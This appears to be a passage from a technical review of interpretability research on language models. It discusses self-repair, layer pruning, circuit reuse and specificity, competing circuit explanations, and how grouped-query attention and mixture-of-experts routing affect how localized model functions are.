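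The measurements conflict less than these descriptions do. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied already had a combined direct effect of 0.57 logits before any ablation, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. Neither finding fits a sudden switch. But their combined effect was positive, so as a group these heads were already helping to write the right name, not opposing it. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, which an already helpful head can also do. "Backup" therefore still seems a reasonable description for these heads, even if their response is gradual.

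The practical consequence for localization is the same as with a true switch. The intact model depends on the main name movers to copy the name, but other heads can do much of the copying without them. Gong and colleagues found that ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their individual effects.

The two accounts give different figures for the effect of normalization, but the figures are shares of different quantities and come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalization could explain at most 4.5 percent of the response in the three counterweights they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda found that it offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Deleting a head's output usually shrinks the stream, while replacing a neuron's activation with one from another statement often leaves the stream about the same size or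 makes it larger. Ahmad and colleagues say that their figure does not apply to deletion. Normalization does seem to be secondary for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because they kept about 80 percent of their increase when Gong and colleagues held the divisor fixed.

A larger limitation is that the dose experiments on modern models cover only one task, which has a one-word answer, and only directions with recognizable vocabulary. Self-repair may work differently during longer answers. Even in GPT-2 small, mean-ablating one of the two core heads would put 40 percent of the prompt pairs outside the range where the law holds.

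### How much each mechanism contributes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divide self-repair into three parts: weaker suppression, changes in all the other components, and normalization. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Self-repair totaled 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalization. The suppressing heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they lost most of their effect after the ablation.

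The 0.51 is the net change across all the remaining heads and MLP blocks, not only the backups, and some of the MLP neurons could be counterweights of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. Dividing the repair this way still shows that neither mechanism accounts for all of it, and that normalization was a fairly small part on this task.

The amount of repair also varies between models. In Pythia 410M, it slightly exceeded a direct loss of 0.5 logits, so the model preferred the right name a little more strongly after the damage. In Pythia 12B, the same direct loss still reduced that preference by about 0.38 logits. The larger model did have backups, since preventing selected heads from responding in a separate test, with a direct loss of 0.85 logits, increased the damage by another 0.30. Some of the other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit,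 but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Removing a whole layer is a cruder test of redundancy. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so if one is removed, the next can still read the stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy when one layer was removed or two adjacent layers were swapped, and that models with more layers were more robust.

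These results seem to suggest that no function depends on a single layer, but removing some layers does much more damage than removing others. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found that deleting layer 17 of Qwen3 8B raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9 percent. Removing several layers together can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent, a total of 17.0. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 percent, as one would expect if the remaining layers had made up for part of the loss after each single deletion.

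If swapping two layers has little effect, their order hardly matters. Both layers still run after the swap, so the result doesn't show that either is unnecessary. Copying one layer's weights over another's removes the overwritten layer's computation and tests whether the copied layer can replace it. Garcia used each test to choose which layers to delete. The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity after removing three layers.

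| Test used to choose the layers | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging two layers | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Copying one layer over another | 48.1 | 39.1 |

The choice of test made a large difference in Qwen and almost none in Llama. So a layer that looks redundant in one test or model may not be redundant in another.

Perplexity also averages over all kinds of text, which can hide the loss of a specific ability. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Summaries mostly remained good, but removing certain layers made the models much worse at mathematics and programming. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen2.5 7B made many more bracket-matching errors when it wrote code.

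Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B damaged even simple arithmetic, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only the first token of each answer, so the model could not have failed just because it rambled or made a mistake partway through a long solution. The two heads that Bair and colleagues found most important for mathematics in the same model are also halfway through it. Removing a middle layer may hurt arithmetic partly because it removes one of these heads, though neither study tested this.

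Further training restored some abilities better than others. After removing a quarter of Llama's layers, Shrestha and colleagues trained the model on answers from the intact version. It regained about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests and similar tasks, but only 63 percent on tasks that required a written answer. In a separate experiment, they trained all the weights of the shortened model on maths word problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before the layers were removed. The remaining layers could learn much of the lost ability, but they did not already have it in a usable form.

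## Whether circuits are stable, task-specific and unique

Researchers who speak of "the circuit" for a task usually assume that the model relies on much the same units for every example, that those units do little else, and that no other set of units would explain the behaviour equally well. Other units can partly replace the ones an experimenter removes, and this self-repair is a reason to doubt that circuits are unique. Recent tests also give reason to doubt that circuits are stable and task-specific, but the results depend heavily on whether the circuit consists of components or neurons.

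### How often the same units recur

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", choosing between two names, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. The extraction works like this:

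1. Score every unit on one example with EAP-IG and keep the top 10 percent as that example's circuit, Cᵢ.
2. Repeat this for 1,000 examples of the task.
3. Put every unit that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits into the task's circuit, S.

Their measure of consistency, the *reuse score*, is the average share of Cᵢ that belongs to S.

In Llama 3.2 3B, each example's circuit has 70 components. If 62 of them belong to S on average, reuse is 89 percent.

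Li and Subramani found a similar figure for components, with a median of 88.6 percent over all models and tasks. The median for neurons was 3.9 percent. Mean component reuse was still 38.5 percent when they counted only components that appeared in every example's circuit, whereas neuron reuse was close to zero even when a neuron had to appear in only 85 percent of the examples.

Part of this contrast comes from the length of the lists. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, far more than most tasks are likely to need, and the order of weakly involved neurons may be close to random. For addition, about 850 of these neurons recurred in at least half of the examples. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent, or 2,400 neurons per example, about 350 recurred. This is a much larger share of the list, and the share also rose for the other five tasks. The strongest neurons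 are therefore more stable than the top 10 percent as a whole, although most still change from one example to the next.

Circuits can become less stable during training. Early in the training of OLMo 2 1B, 44 to 67 percent of an example's components, depending on the task, recurred in at least 95 percent of examples. That share later fell, and it was between 0 and 26 percent for most of the run.

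### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A unit that recurs on every addition problem may also recur on every other kind of prompt. The *specificity gap* tests for this by comparing the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits.

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other five tasks' circuits, one at a time, lowers it by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points. Those five drops average 30 points, so the gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points.

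The table shows the results for both attribution methods. Necessity is relative to a matched random set.

| Units and method | Median reuse (%) | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, removing a task's own component circuit did hardly more damage than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, as were the neurons that Han and colleagues selected for different kinds of reasoning. The 29.4 points may be an underestimate, because the easy and hard science questions are counted as different tasks even though they are nearly the same.

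The neuron results have exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for choosing between names did not change the models' accuracy on that task. Removing the circuits for logical expressions also had little effect, but some of the models were barely better than chance on that task, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Li and Subramani also tried *sparse features* in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, rewrites the residual stream as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature and is meant to stand for one thing. The feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits (a gap of 28.3 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7) and had a tenth as many units. But mean reuse rose only from 9.4 percent for neurons to 17.3 percent for features, and most of the increase came from addition.

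In the sentences about two names, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left Gemma's accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. For a task like this, averaging over more examples would not help, because a circuit made only of recurring features would still omit the ones that pick out the name.

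### Why five heads can be specific when a circuit is not

Bair and colleagues removed five heads from a model, which damaged its mathematical ability but left most other abilities almost intact. Li and Subramani, who found a specificity gap of only 0.7 points for components, removed many more components, and a large share of them were whole MLP blocks. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The table shows the average number of MLP blocks in an example's circuit under EAP-IG.

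| Model | Components in an example's circuit | MLP blocks: addition | MLP blocks: hard science questions | MLP blocks in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70 | 28.0 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 119 | 35.1 | 29.6 | 36 |

The addition circuit of Llama 3.2 3B contains every MLP block in the model. Removing it would ruin almost any task, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising. The random comparison set must come from outside the circuit, so it cannot contain any MLP blocks. This probably makes the necessity scores of such circuits too high, but it does not affect the specificity gap.

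The RelP results support this explanation. RelP's circuits contained at most half of the MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, where the gaps were 13.1 and 13.7 points. They usually contained well over half in the Llama and Qwen models, where the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

Bair and colleagues also excluded heads that their search returned for several unrelated abilities. Li and Subramani similarly split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the exclusive components usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained them. Addition was again the exception. When its exclusive components were removed, it lost 95 percent of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25 percent.

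This filter was weaker than the one Bair and colleagues used. When addition was compared with one other task, a component counted as exclusive to addition if it was absent from that task's circuit, even if it appeared in the circuits for all four remaining tasks. Some "exclusive" components were therefore probably general-purpose, and a stricter filter might have revealed more specificity.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One head sent 76 percent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where unneeded attention often goes. Another sent 74 percent to the body of the prompt, mostly to the parts that mattered for the task. In the sentences about two people, 47 percent of its attention went to the names, and in addition problems 34 percent went to the digits. Such a head seems to have a recognizable function, but many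 tasks need that function.

The two studies agree most on arithmetic. Even Li and Subramani found that the addition circuit was specific in most models when they kept only 1 percent of the components. Neither study separately varied the number of units, the inclusion of MLP blocks and the filtering of shared units, so it is unclear how much each factor matters. Still, both sets of results are consistent with a few specialized components that depend on many unspecialized ones.

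### Circuits depend on the method that finds them

The overlap measure Han and colleagues used gives two 70-component lists a score of 0.23 if they share 26 components and 0.56 if they share 50.

Li and Subramani found that, for the same task, the component circuits identified by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG identified for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Knowing which method someone used would therefore help you predict a circuit's contents more than knowing the task would.

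The main reason is probably that EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores on every task. MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the components in its circuits for the Gemma models, and in one case its circuits for logical expressions and for choosing names were identical. RelP included more heads. But ablating its component circuits did only slightly more damage than ablating matched random sets, so some of the disagreement may come from RelP ranking components badly. Bad ranking would not explain the disagreement over neurons, because the two methods' neuron circuits were about equally necessary but had an overlap of only 0.16.

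Earlier studies took high overlap between two tasks' circuits as a sign that the model solves both tasks with the same algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions, so that inference is unsafe unless the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap much less.

### The case for compact neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that a small circuit of neurons can work across examples. They identified about 200 neurons that match verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 training pairs for each of four sentence patterns, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs per pattern. Mean-ablating all other MLP neurons left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact, while ablating the circuit instead removed nearly all of it. Among MLP neurons, the circuit was therefore close to both necessary and sufficient, but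 the test left the attention heads running.

This is compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani report. The top 10 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is about 46,000, and most of those could change from sentence to sentence while the same 200 determined the verb. Subject-verb agreement also favours reuse, because it involves only two grammatical numbers and the test sentences follow fixed patterns. Circuits have less to share in a task where every example has a different name or fact.

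The connections between the neurons are less compact. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80 percent of the preference.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their threshold selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including ones for "Texas", "capital", and producing the word "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant usually changed the answer as the group's label would suggest. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

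One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect over 50 such questions. Changing its strength could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

This shows that some single neurons clearly influence a particular step, but not that the 23 neurons explain the answer, since Arora and colleagues selected them by hand from the 257, partly for how readable their descriptions were. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They did not look for other sets of neurons that would pass the same tests.

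### Two pathways to the same output

A network with more than one correct circuit is easy to construct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Removing a unit means setting it to 0.

| X | Intact network | Without A | Without B | Without both | A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
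| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If either of two units, A and B, is enough for a network to produce a 1, removing only one of them doesn't change the output. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant, although the network needs at least one of them to produce a 1. B does the same thing whether or not A is there, so this isn't self-repair.

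A test of sufficiency has a different problem, because A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly and so count as three perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the pair. No further preference for simplicity can decide between A and B, since swapping them leaves the network exactly as it was.

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out the circuit with B alone. The real network then outputs 1, but that circuit would output 0 because A has no effect in it. The equivalent test on B rules out A alone, so only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a large model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidates. When no such test is available, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit the evidence, instead of an arbitrary one.

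### Exhaustive searches in toy networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

One study tested whether each sub-network of a neural network could compute XOR on its own, and many did so without error. To interpret a working circuit, the study then assigned a logical operation, such as "and", to each of its neurons. Several different assignments fitted the same neurons' activations.

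Next, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. One can compute XOR in several ways, for example as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If some neurons represent an intermediate step of an algorithm, replacing their activations with those from another input should change the network's output just as replacing that step's value would change the algorithm's. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

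So even the kind of intervention that settled the example with A and B does not guarantee a single answer. XOR is an extreme case, though, because a sub-network only has to be right on four possible inputs, whereas a circuit in a language model has to work on a great many prompts. But a language model also contains vastly more sub-networks, so the toy results cannot show which effect is larger.

### Many circuits for copying

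Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their circuits for copying rarer and more common words. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three extractions per model for each of four frequency bands and a fifth condition that mixed the bands.

The evidence suggests that the models copy rare and common words by similar mechanisms, although the circuits for rarer words were larger and each frequency band had edges of its own. Those edges helped almost as much with the other bands, and repeated extractions from the same band also gave different circuits. Activations were interchangeable between bands, and in the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the conditions were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

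Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. They suggest that several edges in the models can do the same job and that ACDC, which removes edges one by one, has to keep some of them. A small difference in the words can then determine which ones remain. In the example with two pathways, such an algorithm would remove A or B, depending on which it tried first.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same circuit analysis detected the difference. A smaller experiment on verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results like those for copying.

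The tests could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own words only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The edges also connect whole components, so two bands could still use different neurons inside the same MLP block. This is plausible because neurons were much more specific than components in Li and Subramani's experiments.

### Which neurons can change an answer

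In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using questions that take two steps. For instance, to name the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often made the model answer "Simba". Doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

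Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The full group was rarely needed. For the question about *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could often each change it too. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

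These results resemble the example with A and B, except that changing one pathway in that example had no effect, because the other was enough to produce the answer. In these results, changing either subset spoiled the answer, so the model depended on both. The fact that changing either subset alters the output does not make them alternative mechanisms for producing it.

Adding up the neurons' individual effects could explain most of this. Suppose "Scar" leads by 3 logits and changing each of the 12 neurons lowers this lead by 1. Any four neurons then change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7 logits, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons' effects in Yavuz's experiments were roughly additive. Separate sets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but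 for only 4 of the 13 on which it led by 4 or more. He chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirming.

The same groups still worked when he rephrased the original question, but they had much weaker effects on other questions. A circuit found on one question may therefore describe how the model handles that question, not two-step reasoning in general.

Finding that an effect transfers to new questions also does not establish what the neurons do. In a separate test on capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B lowered the preference for the right answer by 27 percent, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations whichever country the question was about, so the model depended on their nearly constant output, not on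 information about the answer.

### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, objects to the view that differing circuits are merely versions of one mechanism. Mahale asks whether two auditors examining the same model would file the same explanation of it, as European rules on technical documentation might require. Mahale tried to extract circuits for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the attribution method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

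The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of its edges. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The statements for two randomly chosen circuits differed 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the share of comparisons that gave conflicting locations fell to 27.1 percent. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2 percent of the time, so the extracted circuits do contain some information about where the behaviour is.

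To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked if they were right and wrong on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed in this sense on 60.3 percent of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given the circuits' overall accuracy, chance alone would produce agreement on 59.7 percent of prompts. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits differ in function as well as structure.

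This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest ones were right about 51 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing between the two names. If two circuits both fail to do a task, their lack of agreement is not evidence of how the model does it. The largest circuits were right about 95 percent of the time and agreed on 92 percent of prompts. Their kappa was also below 0.05, but only because their few errors fell on different prompts, which could easily happen with two slightly damaged copies of one mechanism.

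Mahale also changed far more between extractions than Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the words but kept the method and settings fixed. Their circuits therefore all had to explain the same thing, whereas changing the ablation or the measure of success can change what a circuit has to explain. This makes the two studies compatible. One method may find many equivalent circuits for copying, while different methods find circuits for choosing names that are not equivalent. To decide whether the name-choosing circuits reflect different mechanisms, one would have to compare only those that perform the task well and check whether they correctly predict the effects of changing units outside them.

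## Effects of model size, attention design and expert layers

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear what to expect from larger ones. A larger model has more heads and neurons, so it could carry out a function in several places, and ablating any one of them would do little damage. But each head could also handle fewer functions, so heads might specialize more. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes greater redundancy in larger models as the standard assumption among researchers, and argues that the design of a model's attention blocks matters more than its size.

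### Comparing models of different sizes

In an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and related methods still worked at that size, but the researchers could only partly explain what the attention heads they found respond to. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes tended to solve a task with the same kinds of heads, even when the individual heads changed during training. Circuit analysis can therefore carry over to larger models, but these results don't show whether a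 function takes up a smaller share of a larger model.

Bair and colleagues state that larger models localize abilities more strongly. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when the researchers removed the five heads most important to an ability.

| Model (number of heads) | Maths | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (512) | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
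| Llama 3.2 3B (672) | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (1,024) | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (512) | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (784) | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (1,920) | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

The loss grows with each increase in model size in only two cases, programming in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. For rhyming in Llama, it shrinks as the models get larger. On maths, the largest Qwen model loses less than either smaller one.

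The comparison somewhat understates how localized the ability is in the larger models, because five heads are 1 percent of the heads in Qwen2.5 3B but only 0.26 percent in Qwen2.5 14B. If both models lost the same number of points, the ability would depend on a smaller share of the larger model. A weak model's score also has less room to fall. Counting how many heads it takes to halve each model's score would avoid both problems.

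Bair and colleagues also tested models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores on WMDP and on a general-knowledge test almost to chance, while scores on common sense and reading barely fell. They found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model, and none of their search methods produced a large drop. They suggest that small models use one mechanism for all such questions and that larger ones begin to separate the subjects. The result fits the first expectation at least as well, since the larger model does not depend on one head.

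Xu reports that the share of heads with a recognizable attention pattern stays at 17 to 19 percent in models with 124 to 410 million parameters. But Xu classified only the top-ranked 21 percent of heads in each model, so the share could not have been much higher. When Xu counted heads that showed more induction-like attention than expected by chance, the share varied from 5 to 27 percent across three models with about a billion active parameters.

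On present evidence, a model's size is a poor guide to how localized its functions are. Han and colleagues found no clear trend in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Results on redundancy are also mixed. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers coped better with losing one, but Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia 12B made up for less of the damage than Pythia 410M did.

### Grouped query attention

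To decide where to attend, an attention head computes a *query* vector at the current token and a *key* vector at each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The head then collects a third vector, the *value*, from each token in proportion to its weight. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped query attention*, the heads in a group share their keys and values and differ only in their queries. The result for head i in group g is

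softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g

where d is the length of each key and softmax turns the matching scores into weights that add up to 1. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Developers use this design because a model has to keep the keys and values of all previous tokens in memory while it writes, and sharing them among seven heads cuts that memory by a factor of seven.

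Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were choosing between two names, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the attention heads by how much ablating each one hurt performance, then ablated them in that order until the model had lost 80 percent of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took.

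| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts that the whole family knows | Facts that this model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

One to six ablations were enough in Qwen, compared with up to 135 in Pythia. Pythia 160M could not continue the repeated sequences even before ablation, so its figure for that task means little. Venkatesh concludes that sharing keys and values creates a bottleneck, and that many large models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume because most already use this design.

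However, an ablation in Qwen is a larger intervention than one in Pythia, because it disables a shared set of keys and values and all six or seven query heads that use it. The five heads that Venkatesh found most important for choosing names in Qwen2.5 7B all belong to one group in the first layer. On this task, the Qwen models lose six or seven query heads and the Pythia models two to five, so counting query heads reverses the comparison. On repeated sequences, six ablations in Qwen2.5 7B could disable as many as 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B.

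A large difference remains for facts, but it depends on which facts Venkatesh tested. Pythia 6.9B withstood 92 ablations on the easier facts that all the Pythia models can recall, but only three on the full set of facts it can recall. Venkatesh takes this as a sign that circuits in standard attention shift with the difficulty of the input. The choice of facts can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of model.

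The bottleneck may mostly reflect general damage to the model rather than anything specific to the tasks. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive group for both names and facts is in the first layer, where damage can affect every later layer. One of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found belongs to the same group in Qwen2.5 7B, and removing that head alone lowered the model's scores by about 40 points in both maths and programming. Venkatesh did not test the ablated models on an unrelated task. The control was a random head in the middle layers, which can't show what general damage to the first layer would do.

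After losing a single group, the two smaller Qwen models came to prefer the wrong name. This could reflect general damage rather than the loss of a specific function, since a badly damaged model might simply favour the name that appears twice. The preferences for the right name were also weak to begin with, at 0.3 to 1.4 logits across the six models, compared with the 2.57 that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small.

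Venkatesh gives inconsistent figures for how many ablations it takes to break factual recall in the smallest Qwen model. The table of results gives one, while the text gives eight. Venkatesh's claim that this number drops abruptly from eight to one between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends on the figure in the text. Other measurements do suggest some change. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer lowered accuracy on facts by 36.4 percent in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by more than 90 percent in the other two.

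Even with consistent figures, comparing two model families could not isolate the effect of attention design because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Functions can also be concentrated in models with standard attention, since Xu eliminated 94 percent of Pythia 1B's accuracy on repeated patterns by disabling three heads. All six models that Bair and colleagues tested use grouped attention, so their results can't show how it compares with standard attention. A proper test would require training two models that differ only in attention design, removing equal numbers of query heads from each, and including unrelated tasks.

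### How a model chooses its experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A *router* multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a score for each expert. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the model uses two experts per token, only the first two run, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to their weights. The model can therefore have many more parameters without much more computation per token.

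Findings differ on whether experts specialize by subject, such as medicine or law. Some developers have reported experts that are used more for particular subjects, while other researchers found that routing depends mostly on individual tokens or grammar. If each expert did handle its own subject, these models would already be divided into specialized parts.

The most sceptical result comes from *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and recorded which experts three models used most in each. The overlap between two subjects' lists of most-used experts averaged 0.87. In a model that uses eight experts per token, this means two subjects typically share seven or all eight of their most-used experts.

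However, they normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If multiple-choice prompts end in similar ways, their last tokens may have similar vectors whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that because the router is a single matrix multiplication, tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and go to mostly the same experts. They confirmed this in five models, and also found that prompts on different subjects can use nearly identical experts while the model reads them but different ones once it starts to answer.

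This account also explains part of the disagreement over whether routing depends on tokens or topics, because routing can follow the token in one layer and the topic in another. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" goes to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in computer code. In later layers, where the word's vector contains more information about the context, the experts differ more.

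### Narrow tasks and mixed experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than topics. An AI model labelled several hundred experts based on the passages where each one's output was largest. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and an expert in a Qwen3 model responds to text about Iran's administrative districts. A second AI model could usually use the labels to tell an expert's passages from those of other experts.

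Herbst and colleagues then wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. An ablation would be needed to show that the model depends on it.

Herbst and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could detect 58 properties of text, such as parts of speech, from a single neuron. Classifiers did better with neurons inside experts than with neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, especially in models that use a small share of their experts at a time. This suggests that each neuron has fewer functions in such models. But Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave the mixture-of-experts models many more chances to score well.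 They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

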